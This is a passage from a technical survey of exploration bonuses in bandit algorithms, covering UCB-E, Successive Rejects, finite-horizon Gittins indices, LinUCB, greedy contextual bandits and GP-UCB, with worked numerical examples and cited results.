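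The player usually doesn't know $H_1$. If the player overestimates it, a is too small, and a best arm that starts badly may never recover. If the player underestimates it, the pulls spread almost evenly over the better arms and, in the extreme, over all of them. Audibert and colleagues could not prove that estimating $H_1$ during the run works in general, and they doubted that it does.

They also offer Successive Rejects, a rule without this parameter. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, pulls the surviving arms equally often and drops the arm with the lowest average after each phase. In the ten-arm example with 10,000 rounds, the proved bound on its error probability is about 3 in a million, while the bound for UCB-E stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about 63,000 rounds. Successive Rejects loses at most a factor of order log K in the exponent. According to *Best arm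 Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a seminar abstract from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, Carpentier and Locatelli later proved a lower bound that matches its error probability.

Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, studied the same task with very many arms, sometimes more than a million. They asked whether a budget proportional to the number of arms is enough to keep the probability of a correct choice above zero. Their analysis covers every rule whose bonus depends only on the arm's own number of pulls and shrinks to zero as that number grows, including UCB-E and MOSS. The player recommends the arm with the most pulls.

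If the best arm leads by a fixed gap and the variances are bounded, such rules succeed with a budget proportional to the number of arms, even when rewards have heavy tails. The proof uses the lowest score that the best arm ever reaches. On average, each inferior arm's score falls below that level after a limited number of pulls, which doesn't depend on how many other arms there are.

UCB1 isn't in this class, because its bonus contains ln t, and t includes the pulls of all the other arms. Suppose σ = 1, every inferior arm has a mean 1 below the best arm's, and the budget allows 20 pulls per arm. With a constant coefficient of 3, ruling out an inferior arm takes about 9 pulls. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, it takes almost 20 by the end of the budget if there are a thousand arms and about 34 if there are a million. In Li and colleagues' experiments, UCB1 did much worse than the rules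 in their class and spread its pulls more evenly over the arms.

The result extends to some problems in which the gaps shrink as the number of arms grows, provided the bonus also gives the best arm's score a positive probability of staying above the arm's true mean throughout the run. The UCB(δ) bonus meets this condition.

### When the end of the run is near

A player who wants to maximise total reward gains nothing from exploring in the last round, because there is no later round to use the information in. If the run length is known, the bonus should therefore shrink to zero towards the end, as it does in the finite-horizon Gittins index.

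To define the index, suppose the player can pull an uncertain arm for as long as it seems worthwhile and then switch for good to an alternative that gives a known reward λ per round. The index is the value of λ at which trying the arm first is exactly as good as taking λ from the start. The bonus is the index minus the arm's current average.

With one round left, the bonus is zero and the index equals the average. With two rounds left, pulling the arm loses the bonus b in expectation now, but can produce a gain in the last round if the updated average is above λ. Setting the loss equal to the expected gain gives b. Suppose σ = 1 and the player, who had no prior knowledge, has pulled the arm once. The change in the average from another pull then has a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives b = 0.20.

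With more rounds left, the player can use what the pull reveals for longer. The table gives the bonus for the same arm. The values for ten or more rounds are lower bounds, calculated as if the player decides after one more pull whether to keep the arm for the rest of the run.

| Rounds left | Bonus in widths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | at least 0.64 |
| 100 | at least 1.2 |
| 1,000 | at least 1.7 |

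If there is only one uncertain arm and the alternative is known, pulling the uncertain arm whenever its index is above λ maximises expected reward. Once the player switches to the known alternative, they learn nothing that would make them switch back, and the value of exploring only falls. The best coefficient in this problem shrinks over time, so neither a growing nor a constant coefficient is exactly right for a short run of known length.

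With several uncertain arms, always pulling the arm with the highest index is not generally Bayes-optimal, meaning it doesn't always give the highest expected reward under the player's prior beliefs. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) credits Dan Russo with pointing this out. Gittins proved that an index strategy is optimal for a different problem, with an infinite run and rewards that count for less the later they come. Ren and Zhang note that Lai's 1987 rule, whose coefficient is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(T/N)}$, approximates the Bayes-optimal strategy in long runs.

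Shrinking the bonus over a short run probably reduces regret very little if the coefficient is already small. In a 200-round run with a gap of 0.5 and a constant coefficient of 2, the worse arm has had about 8 pulls by round 100 and about 10 by round 200. The second half therefore adds about 0.8 to the regret, and a smaller bonus there could remove at most that much. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, the worse arm's pulls rise from 13 to 19 between rounds 100 and 200, which adds about 3 to the regret.

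## Linear models, diverse contexts and many arms

In the problems so far, the player learned nothing about one arm by pulling another. When actions share features, one pull can narrow the confidence widths of many actions. Sharing features also raises the bonus coefficient that the theory requires, but in some problems the player needs a much smaller coefficient, or no bonus at all.

### LinUCB

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its mean reward is $\theta\cdot x$, where θ is a vector of d unknown weights. For a news article, the numbers might be its topic, length and age. The player estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. After actions $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ with rewards $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$,

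$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_{s<t} x_s y_s.$$

The matrix V records how much data the player has in each direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The width of an action is $\sigma\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, and the LinUCB rule plays the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta\cdot x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}.$$

Papers on linear bandits usually fold σ into α, so the coefficient in widths is α/σ.

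If each action has its own coordinate, an action with N pulls has width $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda+N}$, as in an ordinary bandit with λ extra pulls. Otherwise, pulling one action can also provide data about others. For example, with d = 2 and λ = σ = 1, every action of length 1 starts with a width of 1. Nine pulls of (1, 0) reduce its width to 0.32. The width of (0, 1) is still 1, but that of (0.8, 0.6) drops to 0.65, although the player has never tried it.

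Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, named LinUCB and used it to choose articles for Yahoo's front page. On a log of more than 33 million events, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features. The coefficient on its bonus is a constant, $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which is 2.36 for δ = 0.05. A click is a reward of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the bonus is 4.7 worst-case widths. They warn that this coefficient may be too large in some applications and that tuning it may improve results.

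### Where the logarithm comes from

The formula for that constant contains neither t nor T, because it assumes that the rewards are independent given the player's actions. They aren't independent in a bandit run, because LinUCB picks each action using earlier rewards, so its later choices carry information about the earlier noise. An ordinary bandit has the same problem when the player stops pulling an arm after unluckily low rewards.

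Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues solved it by extending the averaging argument behind UCB(δ) from a single number to a vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is valid for every action in every round if the coefficient is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S,$$

where S is an upper limit on the length of θ. The first term covers the noise and the second covers the pull of the ridge penalty towards zero. The determinant grows with the data in each direction. For actions of length at most 1, the second logarithm is at most $d\ln(1+T/(d\lambda))$, so the standard coefficient is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$. The factor of d is there because the bound has to cover all d directions at once.

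With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and σ = λ = S = 1, the coefficient is 9.7 for a run of 10,000 rounds and 12.0 for a run of a million. The noise term makes up 8.7 of the 9.7. If the player had fixed all the actions in advance, a noise term of 4.3 would be enough in any one round. In *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "price of adaptivity" and cite Lattimore's 2023 proof that no better bound exists if the actions can depend arbitrarily on past rewards.

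With this coefficient, LinUCB's regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T\log T$. When the bounds hold, a round's regret is at most twice the bonus of the chosen action. The squared widths of the chosen actions add up to about $d\log T$, because each pull of a wide action shrinks the uncertainty in that direction. One factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ comes from this sum and the other from the coefficient. The constants are so large that, in the ten-dimensional example, the guarantee exceeds the largest possible regret until about round 35,000.

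### Any fixed coefficient works on a curved action set

Ben Yahmed and colleagues asked what happens if the player simply ignores the valid coefficient, which they call β, and runs LinUCB with some other fixed α above zero. They proved that regret still grows more slowly than T if the set of actions is smoothly curved, with no corners or flat faces. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

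$$\frac{M}{m}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dT},$$

ignoring factors of log log T. The ratio M/m measures how uneven the curvature is, and equals 1 for balls and ellipsoids. The player never uses β, which appears only in the analysis. For a fixed α, the bound grows like $\sqrt T\log T$. At α = β, it improves the standard guarantee for LinUCB by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$.

The reason is easiest to see when the actions fill a ball of radius 1. The best action is then the unit vector that points along θ. The player chooses an action close to the direction of the estimate, but tilted towards directions with little data, where the bonus is larger. Tilting by a small angle φ loses only about φ²/2 of the reward, so if some direction has much less data than the others, a small tilt towards it raises the score, however small α is. Each tilted action adds data in that direction.

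In two dimensions, a rough calculation without noise shows the data in the neglected direction growing like $0.82\,\alpha\sqrt t$. With α = 1 and a best reward of 1, the player has about 82 units of data in that direction after 10,000 rounds. By then the tilt is just under 4 degrees, which reduces the reward in each round by about 0.2%.

The proof for d dimensions tracks a measure of total data that counts each direction only up to a cap. Suppose the least explored direction has about v units of data. Each round then adds at least about α²/v to the capped total, which can't exceed about dv. So after at most about $dv^2/\alpha^2$ rounds, the data in that direction must have doubled. After a short initial period, every direction therefore has at least about $\alpha\sqrt{t/d}$ units by round t, so the error in the estimate shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$. On a curved set the loss is proportional to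 the square of the error, so a round loses about $1/\sqrt t$ and the whole run about $\sqrt T$. In the regret bound, the α² term is the loss from tilting and the β² term is the loss from errors in the estimate. The bound divides by α because data accumulates faster when the coefficient is larger.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues simulated the rule on the unit ball with d = 10, T = 16,300 and β = 20, averaging 48 runs for each coefficient. Regret grew like $\sqrt t$ at all six settings. The second column of the table compares the theoretical bound with its value at α = β.

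| α | Bound relative to α = β | Rounds in which the true θ lay outside the confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| β/256 | 128 | nearly all |
| β/64 | 32 | nearly all |
| β/16 | 8 | nearly all |
| β/4 | 2.1 | about three quarters |
| β | 1 | none |
| 2β | 1.25 | none |

Regret was lowest at α = β/4, about 40% below the regret at β, even though the regret bound is twice as large at β/4. A confidence set that is wrong three quarters of the time would fit a noise standard deviation of about 2. If so, the best of the six settings was about 2.5 widths, close to the usual constant of 2. These results come from one problem with one shape of action set, and the settings are a factor of four apart, so the best value could be well above or below β/4.

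### How it fails on a diamond

A corner of a polygon is the best action for many different estimates. A small change in the estimate then leaves the player's choice the same, and the player learns nothing about the other directions.

In the counterexample of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the actions form a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±a), and θ = (ε, 1). With a = 1/2 and ε = 1/4, the best action is (0, 1/2), which has a mean reward of 1/2, while (1, 0) has a mean reward of 1/4. The noise has standard deviation 1/8, and λ = 1. They prove that for any α up to 3/16, the player never plays the best action with probability greater than 0.49, and in that case the regret is at least T/4.

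It happens in this way:

1. Before the first round, all estimates are zero, so only the bonuses matter. They are α for the two long corners and α/2 for the two short ones. The player picks a long corner.
2. After three such pulls, the long corners' bonus has shrunk to α/2, equal to that of the short ones. But by now the estimated reward of (1, 0) is about 0.19, and it keeps rising towards 0.25.
3. The best action still has an estimate of zero and a bonus of at most 0.094. Neither changes while the player ignores it, so its score never catches up.

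The one-dimensional lock-in requires bad luck with the best arm, but here the player never tries the best action. The proof guarantees only a probability of 0.49 because it counts only runs whose noise over the first three pulls sums to zero or more. At this noise level, a direct calculation puts the probability above 99.9%.

An α of 3/16 is 1.5 widths, and the customary 2 widths would fail in the same way. Without noise, the player would need more than 4 widths to ever reach the best action. Forcing one pull of it usually wouldn't help either, since the ridge penalty shrinks a first reward of 0.5 to an estimate of 0.1. The valid coefficient includes the term $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ to account for this shrinkage. For 10,000 rounds the coefficient is about 1.6, of which 1.0 comes from that term, and the best action then starts with a score of 0.8. Anyone who lowers the coefficient in LinUCB should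 therefore check the penalty too.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues rely on curvature in their proof but don't claim that it is necessary. Their theorem doesn't cover a finite list of actions, such as a pool of news articles, where something else has to make the player's choices vary.

### Contexts that do the exploring

In a contextual bandit, the player sees a context, such as a patient's medical records, before each choice. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied a greedy player with no bonus. Each arm has its own weight vector, and the player picks the arm with the higher predicted reward for the current context.

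Their main condition, covariate diversity, concerns the contexts X that arrive at random. For every vector u, the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top\,\mathbf 1\{X\cdot u\ge 0\}\right]$$

must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least some fixed $\lambda_0>0$. With two arms, the player's estimates always divide the contexts along a plane through the origin. The condition ensures that the contexts on each side of any such plane vary in every direction.

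Suppose the contexts are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. Any dividing line through the centre leaves half of them on each side, so each arm gets half the pulls whatever the player believes. Each arm gains about 1/8 of a unit of data per round in every direction, or 100 units in 800 rounds. Because the data grow in proportion to t, the squared error of the estimates falls like 1/t. The player then chooses wrongly only for contexts near the true dividing line, where a mistake loses little. If contexts aren't too dense near that line, the loss in round t is about 1/t, and total regret is of order log T, the lowest order any rule can achieve on this problem.

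The result requires exactly two arms and no intercept (a feature that always equals 1). With an intercept, arm A's estimated baseline can fall so far below B's that B looks better in every context, and greedy play never pulls A again. An ordinary bandit has only an intercept, so greedy play can get stuck on the worse arm. With three arms, one can look worse than the better of the other two in every context, even without an intercept.

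Without covariate diversity, the greedy player still succeeds in some runs but suffers regret proportional to T in others. Bastani and colleagues found that their lower bound on the chance of success rises with larger gaps and more initial pulls, and falls with more noise and more arms. They proposed Greedy-First, which plays greedily and, after an initial period, keeps checking whether each arm's data are growing in every direction at the required rate. If they aren't, it switches permanently to a rule that explores. Its regret is of order log T with or without covariate diversity. An arm that is worse for every context will always trigger the switch, because a good player pulls such an arm too rarely for its data to pass the check.

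Greedy play has some practical support. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, dropped the assumption that contexts arrive at random. An adversary who knows the full history picks them, and a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation s then perturbs each coordinate. If all actions share one weight vector, every pull gives the player information about every action. The greedy player then needs no initial data, and regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Td}/s^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows quickly as s shrinks. With s = 0.1 and d = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below T only after 20,000 rounds.

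If each of k arms has its own weights, the player also needs a warm start, because perturbed contexts make an arm's data informative only if the player pulls that arm. A warm start is a set of initial observations of each arm, and the number required depends on the problem but not on T. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{Tkd}/s^2$. Kannan and colleagues give simple examples in which a player with too few initial observations has a constant probability of regret proportional to T.

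Later results are stronger. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that under such diversity conditions, the greedy algorithm's regret rate, averaged over a prior, almost matches the best that any algorithm can achieve on the same problem. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025) lists two papers from 2020 in which LinUCB's regret stops growing under conditions of this kind. Regret can stop growing because the player keeps learning about every arm while playing the best one for each context, and so doesn't need to spend a logarithmic number of pulls on worse arms.

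### Objectives that spread the choices

The objective itself can make the player vary its choices. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies contextual bandits with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, a setup common in training language models on human feedback. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, divided by a number η. The best policy then picks each action at random, with probability proportional to the action's reference probability times $e^{\eta R}$, where R is the action's expected reward, between 0 and 1.

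A player who samples from this formula, using estimated rewards and no bonus, gives every action at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability, or 37% of it for η = 1 and 0.7% for η = 5. Regret grows only like a power of log T, but with a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 for η = 1 and 110,000 for η = 5. When the penalty is weak, Wang and colleagues get better guarantees from a UCB bonus.

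*Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) has a similar result for a player who chooses among image or text generators and wants a diverse mixture of outputs. For one diversity score, a greedy player with no bonus samples every generator at a steady rate after a warm start.

### Many arms, short run

A player who locks in on one arm loses T times the gap between that arm and the best one. If many arms are nearly as good as the best, that gap is probably small, and insisting on the best arm can lose more reward than settling for a good one.

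Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied problems with at least $\sqrt T$ arms, whose means come from a prior distribution such as the uniform one on [0, 1]. No rule can have average regret below order $\sqrt T$ on these problems. Standard UCB does worse because it tries every arm. With uniform means, 5,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, pulling each arm once already loses about 2,500. If the player picks 100 arms at random and ignores the rest, the best of them is typically about 0.01 below the top. Playing that arm throughout would lose about 100, and trying each of the 100 arms once loses about 50. Running UCB on a random $\sqrt T$ arms achieves the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors.

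Having many arms helps greedy play in another way. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bayati and colleagues show that an arm whose mean is within δ of 1 has at least a 20% chance that its average never falls as low as 1 − 2δ. As long as one arm keeps such an average, the player soon abandons any arm whose average drops below it. With uniformly distributed means and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the probability that no arm keeps such an average is about 5% for 300 arms and 92% for 8. Greedy play may well drop the best arm, but with 300 arms there is probably another almost as good.

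For rewards of 0 or 1, greedy play on a random subset of arms achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian rewards, the proved bound is of order $T^{2/3}$.

In simulations with Gaussian rewards, greedy play on a subset of the arms beat every other method, including UCB on a subset and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best given the data. But the UCB baseline used a large coefficient, 5.2 at round 10,000 compared with 4.3 for $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, so the simulations don't show whether greedy play would also beat UCB with a small constant coefficient such as 1 or 2.

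Bayati and colleagues also ran a contextual test with 300 arms and 8,000 rounds, using features from a public letter-recognition dataset. Greedy play on a subset of the arms again had lower average regret than LinUCB with its valid coefficient, with both two- and six-dimensional contexts. With only 8 arms, greedy play did much worse, especially in two dimensions, where the contexts vary least.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach similar conclusions for problems with many, infinitely many or a continuum of arms. They add that the theoretical disadvantage of greedy play is smaller in shorter runs.

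The guarantees for greedy play depend on how many arms lie near the top. Under a uniform prior, the chance that an arm is within a small distance x of the top is proportional to x. If it is proportional to x³ instead, good arms are much rarer, and the proved regret bound for greedy play with Gaussian rewards rises from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{4/5}$. No rule can achieve regret of lower order than $T^{3/4}$ in that case.

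## Gaussian-process models and Bayesian optimisation

LinUCB uses what the player learns about one action to judge others, but only if rewards are linear in the features. A Gaussian process makes the weaker assumption that similar actions tend to have similar rewards. It is the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of something that is expensive to test. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of materials development, which has 5 to 15 variables to set. Each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, so runs are short.

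### The model and GP-UCB

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel gives their covariances. Under the squared exponential kernel, the correlation between two points a distance r apart is $e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. After some noisy evaluations, the player can calculate the mean and standard deviation of the function's value at every point. That standard deviation is the width. Suppose ℓ = 0.2, all widths start at 1 and the noise variance is 0.025. One evaluation cuts the width to 0.16 at the same point, to 0.49 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.80 at a distance of 0.2. At a distance of 0.5, the width hardly changes.

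Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues analysed GP-UCB, the natural UCB rule for this model, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). In each round, GP-UCB evaluates the point where the mean plus $\beta_t$ widths is highest. Earlier problems are special cases of this model. If the kernel treats all points as unrelated, GP-UCB is a UCB rule for an ordinary bandit with a normal prior on each arm. With a linear kernel, it is LinUCB with a penalty of λ = σ².

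### The schedule and what it pays for

For a finite set D of points, Srinivas and colleagues use

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds then hold at every point in every round. The proof assumes that the objective is a random draw from the player's Gaussian process. Given the data so far, the value at each point therefore has exactly the normal distribution that the player calculates, however the player chose the earlier points. So, unlike the proofs for ordinary and linear bandits, this proof needs no extra allowance for data-dependent choices.

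Each confidence bound fails with probability at most $e^{-\beta_t^2/2}$, by the usual Gaussian tail bound, and these probabilities must add up to at most δ over all points and rounds. Each factor inside the logarithm accounts for part of this requirement and adds to $\beta_t^2$ in proportion to its logarithm. The table uses 1,000 points and δ = 0.1.

| Factor | What it pays for | Added to $\beta_t^2$ at round 1 | At round 100 |
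|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert D\rvert$ | bounds at all 1,000 points | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1/δ | a total failure probability of only 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| $t^2$ | bounds in all rounds | 0 | 18.4 |
| π²/6 | the sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 19.4 | 37.8 |
| Coefficient $\beta_t$ | | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The size of the set adds more than time does until round 32, which is roughly the square root of the set's 1,000 points. In a run of 20 rounds, the coefficient rises from 4.4 to 5.6, so it starts at most of its final value.

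For a continuous set in d dimensions, the proof uses a grid that gets finer as the run goes on. The number of grid points grows like $t^{2d}$, which adds $4d\ln t$ to $\beta_t^2$. In five dimensions with δ = 0.1, the coefficient $\beta_t$ is at least 10.9 by round 100.

### Regret and the 2025 bounds

When all the bounds hold, the regret in a round is at most twice the bonus of the chosen point, as in linear bandits. To add up the widths over a run, Srinivas and colleagues use the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$, the most information that any T evaluations can provide about the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

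$$\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\gamma_T}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows like $(\ln T)^{d+1}$, so average regret per round goes to zero.

Srinivas and colleagues also cover the case where the objective is any fixed function whose norm, a measure of its roughness under the kernel, is bounded. Their coefficient for this case is about 700 at round 100, with δ = 0.1, an information gain $\gamma_t$ of 5 and a norm bound $B$ of 1. A later formula, $B+\sqrt{2(\gamma_t+\ln(1/\delta))}$, gives 4.8 for the same values and closely resembles the valid coefficient for LinUCB.

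*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) keeps the growing schedule and improves the other factor in the bound, the maximum information gain. That maximum assumes evaluations spread over the whole set, but GP-UCB soon concentrates them near the function's maximum. If all T evaluations were at one point, the information gain would be only $\tfrac12\ln(1+T/\sigma^2)$, or 2.1 for 200 rounds and a noise variance of 3. In a one-dimensional simulation with that noise variance, the information gain of GP-UCB grew in much the same way from about round 30.

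For the squared exponential kernel, this lowers the regret bound from order $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^{d+2}}$ to order $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^2}$. In five dimensions and 1,000 rounds, the bound drops from about 27,000 to about 220, ignoring constants. One of the two remaining factors of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ comes from the growing coefficient. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, Iwazaki proves regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the smoothness parameter ν is large enough for the dimension. The common choice ν = 5/2 is large enough in one dimension but not in two.

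These bounds hold with high probability and don't apply to expected regret. Their hidden constants also depend on the function being optimised, for example on the height difference between its two highest peaks, so the bounds may be uninformative for a run of 50 evaluations.

### The constants people use

Srinivas and colleagues found their own schedule too cautious when they tested it on random functions over 1,000 points, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds. Dividing $\beta_t^2$ by 5 gave better results. This lowers the coefficient by a factor of 2.24, to 2.0 at round 1, 2.8 at round 100 and 3.1 at round 1,000. The tuned schedule is therefore close to a constant between 2 and 3.

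Software defaults are in the same range. In releases from around 2020, the Python package scikit-optimize used a coefficient of 1.96 for its confidence-bound rule, and the package bayesian-optimization used 2.576. These are the multipliers for two-sided 95% and 99% intervals under a normal distribution, and neither depends on the number of points or rounds. The Python library BoTorch leaves the choice to the user and takes the squared coefficient as input, so entering 2 gives a coefficient of about 1.41.

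Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, note that software packages and published studies nearly always fix the number of evaluations in advance. When the number is fixed at 100 rounds, with 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, a constant of 5.3 is enough for all the bounds to hold at once, which is still at least twice the software defaults.

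Wang, Wang and Wei prefer to stop a run once a bound on the current regret falls below a chosen tolerance. The usual bound is twice the bonus plus a small grid error. They tighten it by using a smaller coefficient to bound the value of the chosen point, since that bound only has to hold at one point. In one dimension, at round 100 with δ = 0.1, that coefficient can be about 4.6, while the schedule gives at least 6.7. Their guarantee requires the player to choose points with the full schedule, so it doesn't apply to a run with a constant coefficient of 2.

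### Randomised coefficients

Takeno and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the player draw the coefficient at random in each round. As Inatsu (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, presents it, the rule for a finite set is

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln(|D|/2)+\xi_t},$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Nothing in the formula depends on t. For 1,000 points, the coefficient is always above 3.5, its median is 3.7, and it exceeds 4.3 in only 5% of rounds.

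The reason this works is fairly short:

1. Pick a failure probability u. With a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln(|D|/(2u))}$, the function's maximum lies above the highest score with probability at most u. The highest score is therefore at least the (1 − u) quantile of the maximum.
2. Now draw u evenly between 0 and 1 in each round. The average of all the quantiles of a quantity is its mean, so the highest score is on average at least as high as the maximum.
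3. The quantity −2 ln u has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which turns the coefficient in step 1 into Takeno's rule.

The expected regret in a round is then at most the expected bonus of the chosen point. A bound may fail in any given round, but looser bounds in other rounds compensate on average. The proof does not need all the bounds to hold at once, so it has no factor for the number of rounds. Expected regret still grows more slowly than T, and Takeno's bound on it is tighter than the one for the original schedule.

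This result applies to expected regret, averaged over functions drawn from the player's own model, and it assumes a finite set of points. On a continuous set, using a grid that gets finer during the run would make the bonus depend on ln t again, because the number of grid points would grow with t.

Inatsu extends the method to problems where the player wants a setting that works well under uncontrolled conditions, such as the weather. The coefficient is then $\sqrt{2\ln M+\xi_t}$, where M is the number of combinations of settings and conditions. Inatsu warns that the distribution must suit the problem and the definition of regret, so the original draw can't simply be copied to other problems.

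Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026), in *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, use randomness to handle several evaluations that run at once. The player fills in each pending result with a random draw from the model and then chooses the next point as usual. The method has expected-regret bounds when combined with several existing rules, and its simple-regret bound doesn't get worse with more parallel workers.

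### A constant coefficient when the objective drifts

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied objectives that change during the run. In their model, the next function is a mixture of the current one and a fresh random function $g_{t+1}$:

$$f_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,f_t+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,g_{t+1}.$$

Two versions of GP-UCB are designed for a reward function that drifts at a rate ε between 0 and 1. One restarts at regular intervals, and the other gradually discounts old data. The exploration coefficient still grows with t in both.

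Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, proved a guarantee for the gradual version with a constant coefficient. Instead of asking for all the bounds to hold throughout the run, they look at one round at a time:

1. The player's bounds should hold at the chosen point and at every point of a fixed grid with $\tau^d$ points, and the function shouldn't change too steeply between grid points. With $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(6/\delta)+2d\ln\tau}$, all of this holds in any given round with probability at least 1 − δ.
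2. When it does hold, the regret in that round is at most two bonuses plus a small grid error.
3. When it doesn't, the regret is at most the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. Since this happens with probability at most δ, it adds roughly δ times that difference to the expected regret of the round.

Over the whole run, the failures add regret proportional to δT. For a static objective, this would keep average regret from going to zero. With steady drift, the best point keeps moving and regret generally grows in proportion to T under any rule, so the goal is to make regret per round small. The failure term then only has to be as small as the regret that drift causes. In two dimensions, with δ = 0.05 and a 20-by-20 grid, the constant is 4.6.

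Drift also prevents permanent lock-in, because the player's data go out of date. Suppose ε = 0.01, the constant is 2, and the player has just learned that the value at some point is exactly −1, so the point's score is also −1. If the player collects no more data nearby, the mean returns towards 0 and the width grows back towards 1, which raises the score to −0.33 after 10 rounds, 0.99 after 100 and 1.73 after 300. The growing width brings the player back to neglected points, as a growing coefficient does in a static problem.

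Slower drift calls for a larger constant. Information stays useful for longer, so a mistake that leaves the player with a wrong picture of the function matters for longer too. In the proof, regret per round from the bonuses shrinks as ε falls, and the player should make δ shrink with it so that failures don't dominate. This gives the approximate formula

$$\beta^2 \approx 2\ln 6+\alpha(1+d)\ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

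where α describes how quickly the information gain per round falls with ε and equals 1/2 for the squared exponential kernel. The logarithm of 1/ε, which is roughly how long data stay useful, takes the place of the logarithm of the run length. A larger constant doesn't always mean more exploration, since widths are smaller when old data remain informative.

Mandl and Kekkonen tested this on a grid of 400 points in two dimensions, with 10,000 rounds and 100 runs for each setting. They also ran a growing coefficient, $\sqrt{0.8\ln(4t)}$, which Bogunovic and colleagues had tuned for practical use. The last column shows when the growing coefficient overtakes the best constant.

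| Drift rate ε | Rounds until the correlation with the old function halves | Best constant in the simulation | Constant from the formula | Growing coefficient passes the best constant at round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 138 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 709 |

At all three drift rates, a wide range of constants gave lower regret than the growing coefficient. The best constant rose with ln(1/ε), as the formula predicts, but was always smaller than the formula's value. The usual value of 2 is close to the best when data stay useful for about a hundred rounds.

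The same formula gives the constant for a player who samples less often. If the objective drifts at ε = 0.01 per day and the player tests it every ten days, the effective drift rate is 0.096 per test, so the best constant would fall from about 2.1 to about 1.5.

The guarantee requires a known drift rate and this particular form of drift. It is also of little use for runs so short that the objective barely changes.

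### What a constant leaves unproved on a static objective

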